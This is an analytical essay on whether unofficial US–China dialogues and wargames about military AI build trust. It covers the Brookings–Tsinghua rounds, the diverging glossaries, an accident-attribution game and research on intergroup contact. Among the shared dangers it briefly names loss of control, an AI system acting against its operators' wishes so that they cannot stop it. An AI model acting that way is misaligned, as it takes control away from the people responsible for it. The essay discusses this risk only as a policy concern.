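# Do Joint Futures Exercises Between Rival States Build Trust on AI Risk?

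## What joint futures exercises are, and what building trust would mean

A joint futures exercise is a structured activity in which people from rival states explore possible futures together. The participants are usually scholars, retired officers and former diplomats, and they mostly explore futures that both countries want to avoid. Unofficial meetings between rival experts go back to the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists began discussing nuclear weapons at the Pugwash Conferences in 1957. American and Chinese experts have held similar meetings about artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. The organisers hope that the meetings build trust, and that trust will help the two governments cooperate on AI risks.

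In one of these sessions, the participants played two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot, and the first country had to persuade the second that the strike was unintentional and that an algorithm had gone wrong. A former senior American official who took part described the session in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The players soon saw that "nobody's going to believe either side". To be believed, a government would have had to do a great deal of work on safety standards and technical openness before the accident.

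If the official's account is right, the players learned something, but it isn't clear that they came to trust each other, and no government had yet done anything. The effects such an afternoon can have depend on who was there, what they did, and what we mean by trust.

### Who sits at the table

Diplomats sort talks between rivals by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), describes these as talks in which political and military leaders discuss ceasefires, treaties and similar matters. Track two means unofficial talks among experts and former officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012) quotes his definition of it as informal contact between members of adversarial groups that aims to develop strategies,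 influence public opinion and organise resources "in ways that might help resolve the conflict". Track 1.5 is a hybrid in which some serving officials take part but speak only for themselves. According to USIP, its advantage is that officials can go beyond their talking points and try out ideas before those ideas enter the policy process.

In practice, track 1.5 and track two overlap. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes participants who range from complete outsiders to officials "acting in their private capacity". Founders Pledge, a philanthropic adviser, has funded several US–Chinese dialogues. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* rarely uses the label "track 1.5", because Chinese participants attend only with the party-state's permission and both sides tend to brief their governments afterwards.

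At most of these meetings, whatever their label, nobody present can bind a government, and both governments will probably hear what happened. R. David Edelman of MIT sees the lack of authority as an advantage. He takes part in the track-two dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he says that experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability".

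### Four ways to work through a future

In a scenario workshop, organisers describe a chain of possible events, and participants discuss how it might start, where each government would misread the other, and what would have helped. Participants need not think the scenario is likely. Chinese and European experts worked this way in four dialogues in 2024 and 2025, which CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. One scenario concerned a military decision-support system that misidentifies civilian ships. Another concerned who would be responsible for the unintended consequences of using AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone.

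In a tabletop exercise, or game, each player or team takes a role and has to make decisions. A facilitator describes the situation, the teams choose their moves, and the facilitator works out the consequences and opens the next round. Afterwards everyone discusses the reasons for their choices. The Green-Land session was a tabletop exercise. The invented names presumably help, since a retired colonel can say what Green-Land would do without saying what China would do.

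A shared scientific model requires specialists from both countries. They agree on equations and inputs that represent a process, such as the spread of a pathogen across a border, and then run the model under different assumptions. Part of the dispute over motives is then about the value of a parameter, and either side can change that value and rerun the model.

In a joint forecast, participants assign probabilities to precisely worded events with deadlines, compare their reasons and revise their estimates. The forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64.

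The format of an exercise affects what anyone can learn about it. A forecasting exercise records a dated number from each participant before and after discussion, so changes of mind are easy to see. A game may well change minds more, but those changes are harder to see because the evidence is mostly participants' memories.

### Shared dangers and the security dilemma

Rivals who work through futures involving AI might find that they share four dangers. The first is accidental escalation, as in the Green-Land case, where an AI system errs and the other side mistakes the error for an attack. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as an outcome where "AI itself wins the race". The third is misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists or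 criminals who use AI for biological weapons or hacking. Edelman says that both governments clearly worry about this. The fourth is racing, in which developers who fear falling behind shift resources from reducing risk to improving capability (Guest and Williams, *Topics for track IIs*, 2024).

These dangers require different amounts of trust. Neither government gains much if terrorists get hold of a pathogen, so each has reason to guard against that whatever the other does. Slowing down a race takes more trust, because the side that slows down loses ground if the other cheats.

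Racing is also an example of what political scientists, following John Herz in 1950, call the security dilemma. A state that feels insecure arms itself. Its rival cannot tell whether the arms are for defence, assumes they may not be, and arms in turn. Both end up less safe, even though neither meant any harm. Founders Pledge gives a Soviet example. After the Nixon administration renounced biological weapons, Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a ploy. Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme, wrote that they took the continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of hidden offensive work. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. States could make the same mistake with AI. Some techniques that make a system safer also make it better at following instructions, and therefore more useful to an army, so a rival may read a safety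 programme as a military build-up.

If the United States and China are in such a spiral, better information about each other's intentions could slow it. This is the main theoretical argument for bringing their experts together, and it assumes that neither side is hostile. If one side is hostile, a good exercise should reveal that and leave the other side's experts more worried than before. They would still be better off with more accurate beliefs.

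### Four outcomes under one name

Founders Pledge complains that public discussions of track two are "often extremely fuzzy" because they invoke common ground and trust without explaining how either affects what states do. The discussions are fuzzy partly because "building trust" can refer to at least four outcomes: understanding the rival's view, fearing the same danger, trusting the rival, and obtaining a commitment from a government. The Green-Land accident shows how one of these can occur without the others.

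An American player might learn that the Chinese players would take any claim of an accident for a lie, and learn why. He would then understand them better but have more to fear than before. Or both teams might conclude that AI weapons will sooner or later hit the wrong target, and that this could start a war. They would then fear the same danger, yet each may still expect the other to deploy first and apologise afterwards. Edelman describes his own dialogue in roughly these terms, as resting on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

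Trust, in the sense that matters for agreements, is the belief that a rival will keep its side of a bargain even when it could gain by breaking it. A Blue-Land officer who has watched Green-Land honour a notification agreement for twenty years, even when it would have gained by staying silent, may rely on the next agreement without knowing what Green-Land's leaders think about AI. Governments can also act without trust. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

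Trust can also mean trusting information, which is different from trusting a promise. Founders Pledge describes this in Bayesian terms, with trust setting both how suspicious someone is at first and how far new evidence changes their mind. Some invented numbers show why the Green-Land players got stuck. Suppose Blue-Land thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a strike like this one was an accident, which is odds of 1 to 4. Green-Land says it was an accident, but it would say so in either case, so the estimate stays at 20 per cent. Green-Land then hands over test records and flight logs, which Blue-Land thinks it would be four times as likely to see after a real accident as after a staged one. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If Blue-Land suspects that Green-Land forges its logs, the multiplier falls towards one, at which the records would not change the estimate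 at all.

Organisers have different aims. *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review for USIP by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), distinguishes relationship-focused dialogues, meant to build empathy and understanding, from outcome-focused ones, meant to produce proposals that negotiators can use. It cites a survey of more than 100 USIP-funded projects in which over half were relationship-focused and over 30 per cent were outcome-focused. It would be unfair to fault a relationship-focused meeting for producing no treaty, but counting the friendships it produces as progress on AI risk requires some account of how they influence a government.

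### From the room to a kept promise

For such an account to be true, the exercise must change what participants believe, and they must carry their new beliefs or ideas to policymakers, a step specialists call transfer. The government must then make a commitment and comply with it.

Scholars of track two have long described similar chains of steps. Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, separates a workshop's methods, the changes in its participants and the effects on the conflict, and insists that practitioners argue for each connection and test it where they can. Kaye (2007), in *Talking to the Enemy*, asks separately whether dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia taught participants to think about security more cooperatively and whether official policy changed. Her paper for the Clingendael Institute, *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, divides the path into the socialisation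 of elites, the filtering of ideas and their transmission into policy. Those steps end at policy, but an agreement on AI is worth little unless the parties keep it, so the chain must also include compliance.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. To test whether an exercise changes beliefs, researchers would privately ask participants for specific estimates, such as the chance that a claimed accident is genuine, before the exercise, after it, and again some months later. They would also ask the same questions of similar people whom the organisers had randomly assigned to a later session. Fisher and colleagues note that researchers have made limited use of randomised experiments, and that some studies find the gains reversed after participants have been home for a while, especially if the conflict continues. Their review covers entrenched conflicts between identity groups, so it applies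 only loosely to weapons experts from two great powers.

The best evidence of transfer comes from the government that receives the idea. It could be a dated briefing note, a phrase that appears in the exercise and later in an official text, or the recollection of an official who has no stake in the meeting and remembers where the idea came from. Even a close match can mislead, because Founders Pledge reports that officials sometimes ask track-two participants to float an idea for them. In those cases, the government already had the idea before the meeting.

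A government that makes a commitment after an exercise might have made it anyway. Records showing that the government was undecided, and then made its choice because of an idea from the exercise, would be strong evidence that the exercise mattered. Correlations are much weaker evidence. Founders Pledge cites a study in which official mediation combined with unofficial talks was 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone, but advises against relying on it because of selection effects and confounding. For example, governments already inclined to settle may be more likely to let their experts meet.

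The test of whether a state will keep a promise comes when it would gain by breaking it. If both sides answer a hotline in the hours after a collision at sea, that is some evidence about whether they will keep their promise to answer it, whereas answering on a quiet afternoon shows only that the line works.

If each of the four links in this chain held half the time, given that the previous ones had held, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen. An exercise could still be a good bet, since the stakes are very large and Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000. Intelligence channels also offer a shortcut. The former official in DefenseScoop's article assumes that someone at every meeting is there to collect information on the Americans, and welcomes it because reports travel faster that way. A government can therefore learn from an exercise even if no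 participant changes his mind, though this kind of learning does not amount to trust.

Most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from people who attended them, and their testimony is weak evidence of the meetings' effects. They chose to go, and were probably easier to persuade than colleagues who declined. Organisers depend on grants, so they have reason to report success. Founders Pledge, itself a funder, says that self-promotion makes some of the historical claims hard to evaluate. Rouhana adds that, apart from money, practitioners have cognitive and motivational reasons to overestimate their own impact. There is also usually no comparison group, so if a participant fears AI more in 2026 than in 2019, it is hard to tell whether the meetings or seven years of news about AI caused the change.

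The Green-Land story is also weak because an American, not a Chinese player, called the game "a big eye-opener for the Chinese." The Chinese players may have known all along that nobody would believe in the accident, or they may have drawn a different lesson. Participants are much better witnesses to what people said in the room than to what the other side learned, and they are more credible when their account does not flatter the process. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, says some rounds felt as though they made no progress at all.

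## Inside the US–Chinese scenario exercises on military AI

The dialogue that Hass describes, between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS, is the best-documented joint futures exercise on AI. It grew out of a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019, where Brookings staff asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, gave this account in January 2025 at a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

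Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, said at the webinar that people in both capitals had begun to talk about an AI arms race, but the two countries had almost no way of discussing it with each other. He and his colleagues feared that this lack of communication would contribute to a security dilemma. The founders began with only two countries because, in Meserole's reading of history, the norms against nuclear proliferation started bilaterally and spread from there.

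Recent rounds have brought together 30 to 40 people. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Biden, has led the American team since about 2023. CISS's notice of the twelfth round (2025) lists the US Air Force's former chief of AI testing and an executive from the AI company Anthropic among the team's members. On the Chinese side, CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law, and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified." Both governments know what happens at the rounds. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report that the two institutes invited official observers and sent summaries to government departments.

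### Private meetings and written memos

Meserole credits a few habits with making frank talk possible. The teams agreed at the outset to keep the meetings private, and they published nothing for the first few years. They also left time for dinners and side conversations. When the pandemic pushed the dialogue online, the participants already knew one another, which he thinks helped a good deal. The organisers also hoped that discretion would help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly, as they wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

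Before the early rounds, each team also wrote memos explaining how it understood certain topics and sent them to the other. Meserole thinks the memos on failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong, had the most effect. He reasons that if American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't know how unreliable AI weapons can be, they will expect China to deploy such weapons early and without safeguards, and will feel pressure to skip safeguards themselves. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans, so both countries may rush untested weapons into service because each has underestimated the other's caution. A competent memo corrects that belief by showing that the other side understands the risks. Meserole says the memos helped participants argue against people who wanted to "put the pedal to the metal" on military AI.

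A memo of this kind is probably better evidence than a promise, because anyone can promise to be careful, but it is hard to write a good account of how AI fails without understanding the failures. But scholars and retired officers wrote these memos, and a country whose experts understand the failures may still have commanders who deploy AI early. Meserole doesn't name any weapons programme that either military slowed down.

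### Two glossaries

The teams found early on that they were using the same words for different things. Xiao says they were encouraged to address this by the example of the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. The Chinese team proposed 64 AI terms and the American team 42, with 25 terms on both lists. In September 2023 the teams still planned to release a joint glossary, according to CISS (2023), but by February 2024 they had decided to compare their definitions without merging them. They published separate glossaries in August 2024, and the Americans added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

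The dialogue produced two glossaries that differ on some of the most important terms, although Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, calls the result a common glossary. The American experts, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), use the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Chinese experts, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), follow their government in dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five traits: it is lethal, no human can intervene during the whole mission, nobody can stop it once it is active, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways humans cannot predict.

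A drone that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. If its operator can recall it, though, it isn't an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because someone can stop it. If the two governments agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without defining the phrase, China could keep such a drone in good faith and the United States could accuse it of cheating.

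"Meaningful human control" has a similar problem. For the Americans, it requires that operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether a strike is lawful, and use a weapon that the military has tested and trained them on. The Chinese experts note that the phrase isn't an official military term. They take it to mean that a human confirms the weapon's actions at critical points, such as just before a strike. An operator who approves every strike within two seconds would seem to meet the Chinese description but not the American one. Still, the experts may agree more than these definitions suggest. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow who replied to Sisson, complains that human control is often little more than formal approval.

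Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, sees the differences as the point of the work. China Daily quotes her as saying that by comparing definitions, "we could begin to map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge." The glossaries are also the best evidence that the participants learned something, since anyone can read both and check. What they learned may not have made them more trusting. An American who discovers how few weapons China considers unacceptable understands China more accurately but may also worry more.

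### From hypotheticals to mixed teams

The teams invented cases of military AI going wrong because there were few real ones, and because definitions don't show what a government would do after its drone has sunk a ship. Xiao and Zhu list scenarios about lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios. At the Brookings webinar, she said the first ones were simple hypotheticals, which she hoped would get people away from their scripts. Even the first attempt included nuclear weapons, and she had wondered whether the group was ready for that, but it was. Later the Americans and the Chinese took turns presenting scenarios. When they eventually met in person, they played games in which Americans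 and Chinese on the same team dealt with an AI mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war.

Schneider wanted players to focus on dangers that neither country wants instead of "us versus them," so the scenarios deliberately left unclear whether China or the United States was at fault. If a Chinese drone sinks an American ship, the Chinese players have a reason to defend China, whereas if either country could have made the mistake, both teams can discuss how to prevent it and what they would need to hear from the other side.

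This choice has a drawback. Schneider says that one can design games mainly about competition, but that she used these to look for similarities. An exercise that begins with an accident nobody wanted will tend to end with agreement that accidents are bad. In a real crisis, the two governments would first have to work out whether the event was an accident, while a player who has just read the designer's description may already know. Mixed teams have a similar drawback. They probably help players form friendships and work out solutions, but when a mixed team decides to hold fire, it is hard to know whether the Chinese players would have done so on their own.

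The choice of scenarios was informative. When a team writes a scenario, it has to decide which dangers it most wants to discuss, and the other team sees what it chose. Schneider says that the American and Chinese teams proposed different kinds of scenarios, and that the difference showed where each saw the biggest dangers. She gave no examples, so outsiders know that the participants found the difference useful, but not which dangers each side chose.

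The exercises have continued. At the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, Schneider ran a crisis simulation in which groups discussed how AI might set off a conflict and how to contain it, according to CISS (2024). CISS reports that participants in Munich in February 2025 worked through a scenario about AI in command and decision-making. In Dubai that November, they did one exercise on threats from non-state actors and another on AI systems that behave inconsistently, but CISS's notice of the thirteenth round (2025) gives these only a single sentence. The institute's short notices of the Venice round in October 2024 and the Munich round in February 2026 don't mention an exercise, though there may have been one.

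The early scenarios were mostly about weapons, such as the drones discussed in 2019. By the time the experts met in Dubai, they were also comparing what they meant by "loss of control", and they discussed it again in Munich in 2026, along with the misuse of AI by non-state actors, according to CISS (2026). The discussions now also cover pathogens and AI alignment.

### What the participants say changed

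Nearly all the evidence about the effects of these games is testimony, and most of it comes from a one-hour webinar that Brookings hosted in January 2025. The dialogue's funder opened the webinar, and the moderator and all five panellists had taken part in the dialogue. Neither institute appears to have published the players' moves or a survey of their views before and after a game.

Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai, gave the most specific account of learning from the games. He said they helped him understand how a conflict involving AI might unfold, with AI giving commanders better information faster but also creating uncertainties that could lead to escalation. He recalled that almost everyone in the room kept stressing the need for a human in the loop. He came away believing that countries should restrain themselves in developing and using military AI, and that they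 urgently need rules. He didn't say what he had thought before the games, so he may already have believed some of this.

Lu also drew a lesson from his own field, cyberspace, where governments have spent years negotiating norms for responsible behaviour. They can't easily verify whether anyone follows these norms, so they accuse one another of cheating. Lu hopes that AI safety will go better because it is more technical and because nobody wants AI to get out of control. Kahl is less hopeful about verification, which is also difficult for AI. In his reply to Sisson, he points out that an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and that an inspection thorough enough to find out might expose military secrets.

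Xiao concluded that the dialogue had met its original aims and had built "mutual understanding and the trust among our experts." She stressed that this was her personal view, and added that tension between the two countries had limited progress, with new sanctions making the meetings harder. Her later writing about the governments is more pessimistic. In her reply to Sisson, she argues that the two countries still need to rebuild basic mutual trust, and Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that they may find it difficult to become partners in AI. These views are consistent, since a few dozen experts can come to trust one another over seven years even if their governments do not.

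Kahl pointed out that the experts had concluded that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and that the two presidents endorsed the same principle in November 2024. This doesn't establish whether the experts' work influenced the presidents. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on how its military may use AI, but even after the meetings she was still waiting for something comparable from China.

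The teams also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Hass said his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about when AGI would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all. Lu, speaking for himself, agreed and thought the current technical path, which relies on ever more data and computing power, would not lead to AGI.

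Dong offered several explanations. In her view, Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as something that grows through experience and never reaches a final state, so they are wary of claims that someone will complete it. Chinese start-ups also have less patient investors than American ones, and need products that make money soon. She denied that Chinese experts were sceptical about AI in general, and said many expected breakthroughs within five years. They mainly doubted that large language models were the only route. Xiao added that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about this among themselves, and that some strongly believe AGI is coming.

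The philosophical explanation seems weaker than the financial one. Scientists within both China and the United States disagree about whether language models will lead to AGI, so a difference in national traditions does little to explain the dispute. Lu himself later put more weight on institutions. In the collection that CISS published in June 2026, he contrasts an American strategy of pushing a few frontier models as far as possible with a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through the economy, and notes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI.

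This disagreement affects what the two sides can usefully discuss. People who expect AGI within a few years will want to talk about losing control of it, and may see an agreement about drones as a distraction. Those who think AGI is far off may suspect them of exaggerating, or of looking for a reason to slow China down. Schneider argued that whether a system counts as AGI matters less than whether leaders believe it is good enough to make their strategic decisions for them. A group can write a scenario about a leader who believes this without agreeing on whether the leader is right.

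### An accident that nobody believes

The Green-Land and Blue-Land game was part of a different dialogue. DefenseScoop doesn't name the dialogue's organisers, but the meeting it describes took place in Thailand in May 2024, a month before the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Bali. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the dialogue around 2020. The participants were then working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and they too found that they were misunderstanding each other. For example, where the Americans wrote "system", the Chinese might write "platform".

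According to the former senior official who described the game, the Chinese participants liked to begin with general principles, and the Americans used scenarios to show that principles weren't enough. The dead pilot made a good example. If Green-Land and Blue-Land had both signed a statement promising to keep humans responsible for their weapons, Green-Land could still say after the strike that it had kept the promise and the algorithm had failed. Blue-Land couldn't check this, and the statement wouldn't specify any evidence it could request. Blue-Land would want to know how Green-Land had tested the weapon, what the weapon's records showed, and who would examine them.

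So the group took up testing, and then accident investigation. The official didn't expect China to let America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, look into an accident involving a Chinese weapon, and the United States would presumably refuse a similar Chinese request. The group therefore began drafting standards for how each country should investigate its own accidents. These were meant to reassure the other country that investigators would find the cause and that the military would keep the weapon out of service until it fixed the fault.

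The more reliable a weapon is, the harder it is to believe that it misfired. In the earlier example, Blue-Land started with odds of 1 to 4 that the strike was an accident, and Green-Land's records multiplied them by four, making them even. Suppose Green-Land improves its testing until accidents are ten times rarer, while deliberate strikes are as likely as before. Fewer pilots die, but when a strike does happen, the odds that it was an accident are only 1 to 40, and the same records raise them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. A country with good testing therefore needs better evidence after an accident, and a report by its own investigators may not be enough.

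It's less clear how much the game itself achieved. The official says it helped convince the Chinese participants to discuss details, but also that the Americans already wanted to do so and chose scenarios that would make the case for it. Any effect the game had therefore came from one side persuading the other. The article also relies on interviews from before the Thailand meeting, where the Americans hoped to finish the testing standards, so it doesn't show whether they succeeded.

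Similar ideas from members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue provide some indirect support. Kahl proposes that the two countries develop a shared list of incident types, exchange their principles for testing military AI, and agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled weapon does something unintended. Sun suggests joint crisis simulations, and crisis channels with technical means of telling a real malfunction from a deliberate attack. Xiao warned in 2026 that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. The two groups may have influenced each other or read the same articles, but people on both sides worry about the Green-Land problem.

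One conversation about testing went badly. The former official recalls that when the group was discussing acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested "a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he was comfortable with a 25 per cent risk of an accident. He replied, perhaps jokingly, by asking what harm that would do: "One dead American?"

The number means little until someone says what it applies to. If a weapon has a 25 per cent chance of an accident each time a commander uses it, the chance of at least one accident in ten uses is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. If the 25 per cent applies to the weapon's whole service life, the weapon is much safer. A country could also define an accident so narrowly that almost nothing counts as one. Two governments that agreed on "99 per cent safety" might therefore have agreed on very little, just as a ban on unacceptable weapons might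 ban very little.

The exchange also shows that the Chinese and American participants were willing to offend each other, which suggests that the meetings went beyond politeness. But it is extremely weak evidence of China's attitude to accidents, because it rests on one American's memory of a single remark by a man who may have been trying to be funny in a second language.

Critics of these meetings worry that China uses them to collect intelligence. The former official replies that spies' reports travel fast, but this addresses only what the Americans mean to say, not what they might reveal by accident. Players in a game have to make decisions under pressure, so an observer may learn how American officials think about retaliation even if nobody mentions a secret. Invented countries and retired players reduce this risk but don't remove it. Shanahan says he sometimes feels cynical too, but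 goes into every meeting "with my eyes wide open."

The Americans are learning about China at the same time. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argue that the governments' own AI talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. If both sides come partly to collect information, each has a reason to keep coming but also a reason to be guarded about what it says.

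### When outsiders play the Chinese side

Most wargames about China include no Chinese government experts, so other people play the Chinese leaders. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* gives a first-hand account of one such game, run by the Hoover Institution in the autumn of 2025. The author played a senior Chinese general. The Chinese team was trying to be cautious when one of its AI-enabled systems malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of those on board. American politicians called for revenge, US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and the players' intelligence reports suggested that President Trump was close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan. The two countries were soon on the brink of war.

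The accident is much like the one in the Green-Land game, but the Hoover designers could do things that would be difficult in a joint game. They could name Taiwan and Trump, and they could make China the country at fault without insulting any of the players. The players could also discuss how to exploit an opponent's weakness without revealing their thinking to that opponent. This kind of game is probably better for a government that wants to test its own plans.

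The weakness of using a stand-in for the Chinese general is that the general's decisions reflect the stand-in's beliefs about Chinese generals. If the stand-in assumes that Beijing would apologise quickly after an accident, the American team learns to expect apologies, and nobody in the room is in a position to object. A retired Chinese colonel can say that the army would never admit fault so soon, or that Beijing would read joint patrols with Taiwan as preparation for war. Unlike a stand-in, he can also be surprised by the Americans and tell people at home about it.

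The colonel is an imperfect source too. He has left the army, may not know how today's leaders would decide, and may say what he thinks his government wants the Americans to hear. But his mistakes are likely to differ from those Americans make about China, so his answers are worth comparing with theirs. Schneider is well placed to make the comparison because she has designed games for the joint dialogue and directs Hoover's wargaming programme. She could present the same malfunction to Americans playing China and to Chinese experts, and see how often their responses match.

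## Whether participants come to see the rival differently

Nobody appears to have published measurements of participants' beliefs before and after a US–Chinese AI exercise. The best substitute is research with comparison groups on civilians in divided countries, students, and ordinary Americans and Chinese surveyed about a military crisis. In these studies, meeting the other side has a better record than imagining its point of view.

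### Meeting the other side

The study that most resembles a joint exercise comes from Sri Lanka, then divided by a long ethnic conflict. Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, compared people who had attended a four-day peace workshop with two control groups. About a year later, the participants still showed more empathy than the control groups towards members of the other ethnic group.

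The delay makes this result more convincing. People who have just spent four days together may tell the organisers what they hope to hear, and a year is long enough for most of that politeness to wear off. But the participants may already have been more sympathetic than the control group before the workshop. A second control group makes this less likely, though only random assignment would deal with it properly. Malhotra and Liyanage also found a difference in empathy, which isn't the same as trust. A Sinhalese participant might feel sorry for Tamil families and still expect the Tamil rebels to break the next ceasefire.

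The contact hypothesis holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against it, especially if the groups have equal status and work on a common task. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) reviewed 27 experiments that randomly assigned participants and measured the outcome after a delay, and concluded that contact "typically reduces prejudice." The average effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about its 65th percentile. According to *Has intergroup contact delivered* (Lowe, 2024), this is almost the same as the average in an influential 2006 review, even though most of the studies in that review had weaker designs.

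However, the effects were smaller for racial and ethnic prejudice, and the reviewers noted a lack of experiments on such prejudice among adults. Retired colonels are very different from the people in these studies. Their suspicions also differ from prejudice, because a colonel who thinks the rival's navy would conceal an accident may be right. Contact hasn't necessarily failed if it makes him like Chinese officers more without changing that belief.

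Contact can change how people treat another group without changing what they think of it. In a Nigerian experiment that Fisher and colleagues cite, Scacco and Warren brought young Christian and Muslim men together in computer classes. Prejudice hardly changed, but those in mixed classes discriminated less. For AI risk this would be a fairly good result, because whether a duty officer answers the hotline matters more than how the officer feels about the caller. Still, treating a classmate fairly carries little risk compared with telling a rival military about a failed weapon.

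Some contact worsens attitudes. Steinmayr (2021) found that exposure to refugees reduced support for the far right in Austria, whereas Hangartner and colleagues (2019) found that it increased such support in Greece. Both studies suggest that the effect depends on whether people have sustained, positive dealings with the newcomers or merely see them arrive. A dialogue that has met 14 times is probably closer to the Austrian case, while a one-off conference at which delegations read out statements may be closer to the Greek one.

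Li and Shi, in *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, tested a much lighter kind of contact with Americans and Chinese. They told some survey respondents that they each had a partner in the other country who would see their answers, and gave some of them personal details about the partner. Among respondents not told of a partner, about 65 per cent of the Chinese and 59 per cent of the Americans viewed the other country unfavourably. Respondents with a partner were more favourable, and even learning that the partner liked chocolate ice cream helped.

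An opinion of China that improves because of ice cream can probably worsen again within a week. Politeness may also explain much of the change, since respondents knew that their partner would read what they wrote. Delegates at a dinner are under the same pressure to be polite. Li and Shi also found that respondents rated their partner's country far lower when they learned that the partner disliked theirs. Frank meetings therefore risk making opinions worse. An American who has heard a Chinese official ask what harm one dead American would do might go home thinking less of China than when he arrived.

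### Imagining the rival's view

Besides putting rivals in contact, most joint exercises require players to work out how the other government would interpret a strike or an apology. Psychologists call this perspective-taking. It differs from sympathy, because a general may want to know what an opponent fears in order to threaten him more effectively. JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes a "growing chorus" of scholars and commentators who believe that leaders and publics would be more peaceful if they considered other countries' perspectives. The hope is reasonable, because seeing a rival's defensive moves as the rival sees them ought to slow a security dilemma.

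Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in 2016 with matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics, and published the results in 2024. They used two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii, and asked respondents why each country had acted as it did and how their own country should respond. Some respondents had to consider how the other side saw the situation before answering. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, gives the fullest secondary account of the study.

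Respondents in both countries believed that their own side acted defensively and that the other side had offensive motives, which is the thinking behind a security dilemma. The pattern was stronger in China, where respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

Taking the other side's perspective made Americans more willing to answer a de-escalation with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after an American de-escalation, which they took as a sign of weakness. Abbe explains that Chinese respondents already tended to see American actions as signals of resolve rather than trust, and that thinking about the American perspective strengthened this tendency.

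The same exercise can produce both results when, for example, a rival withdraws its warships from a disputed area. If China withdraws, an American who imagines Beijing's view may think that the Chinese were frightened, pulled back to calm things down, and would welcome a similar gesture. If the United States withdraws, a Chinese respondent who imagines Washington's view may think that the Americans are bullies who only retreat when someone stands up to them, and may conclude that pressure works and China should apply more of it. Both have tried to imagine what the other side thinks, but each has had to rely on what he already believed about it.

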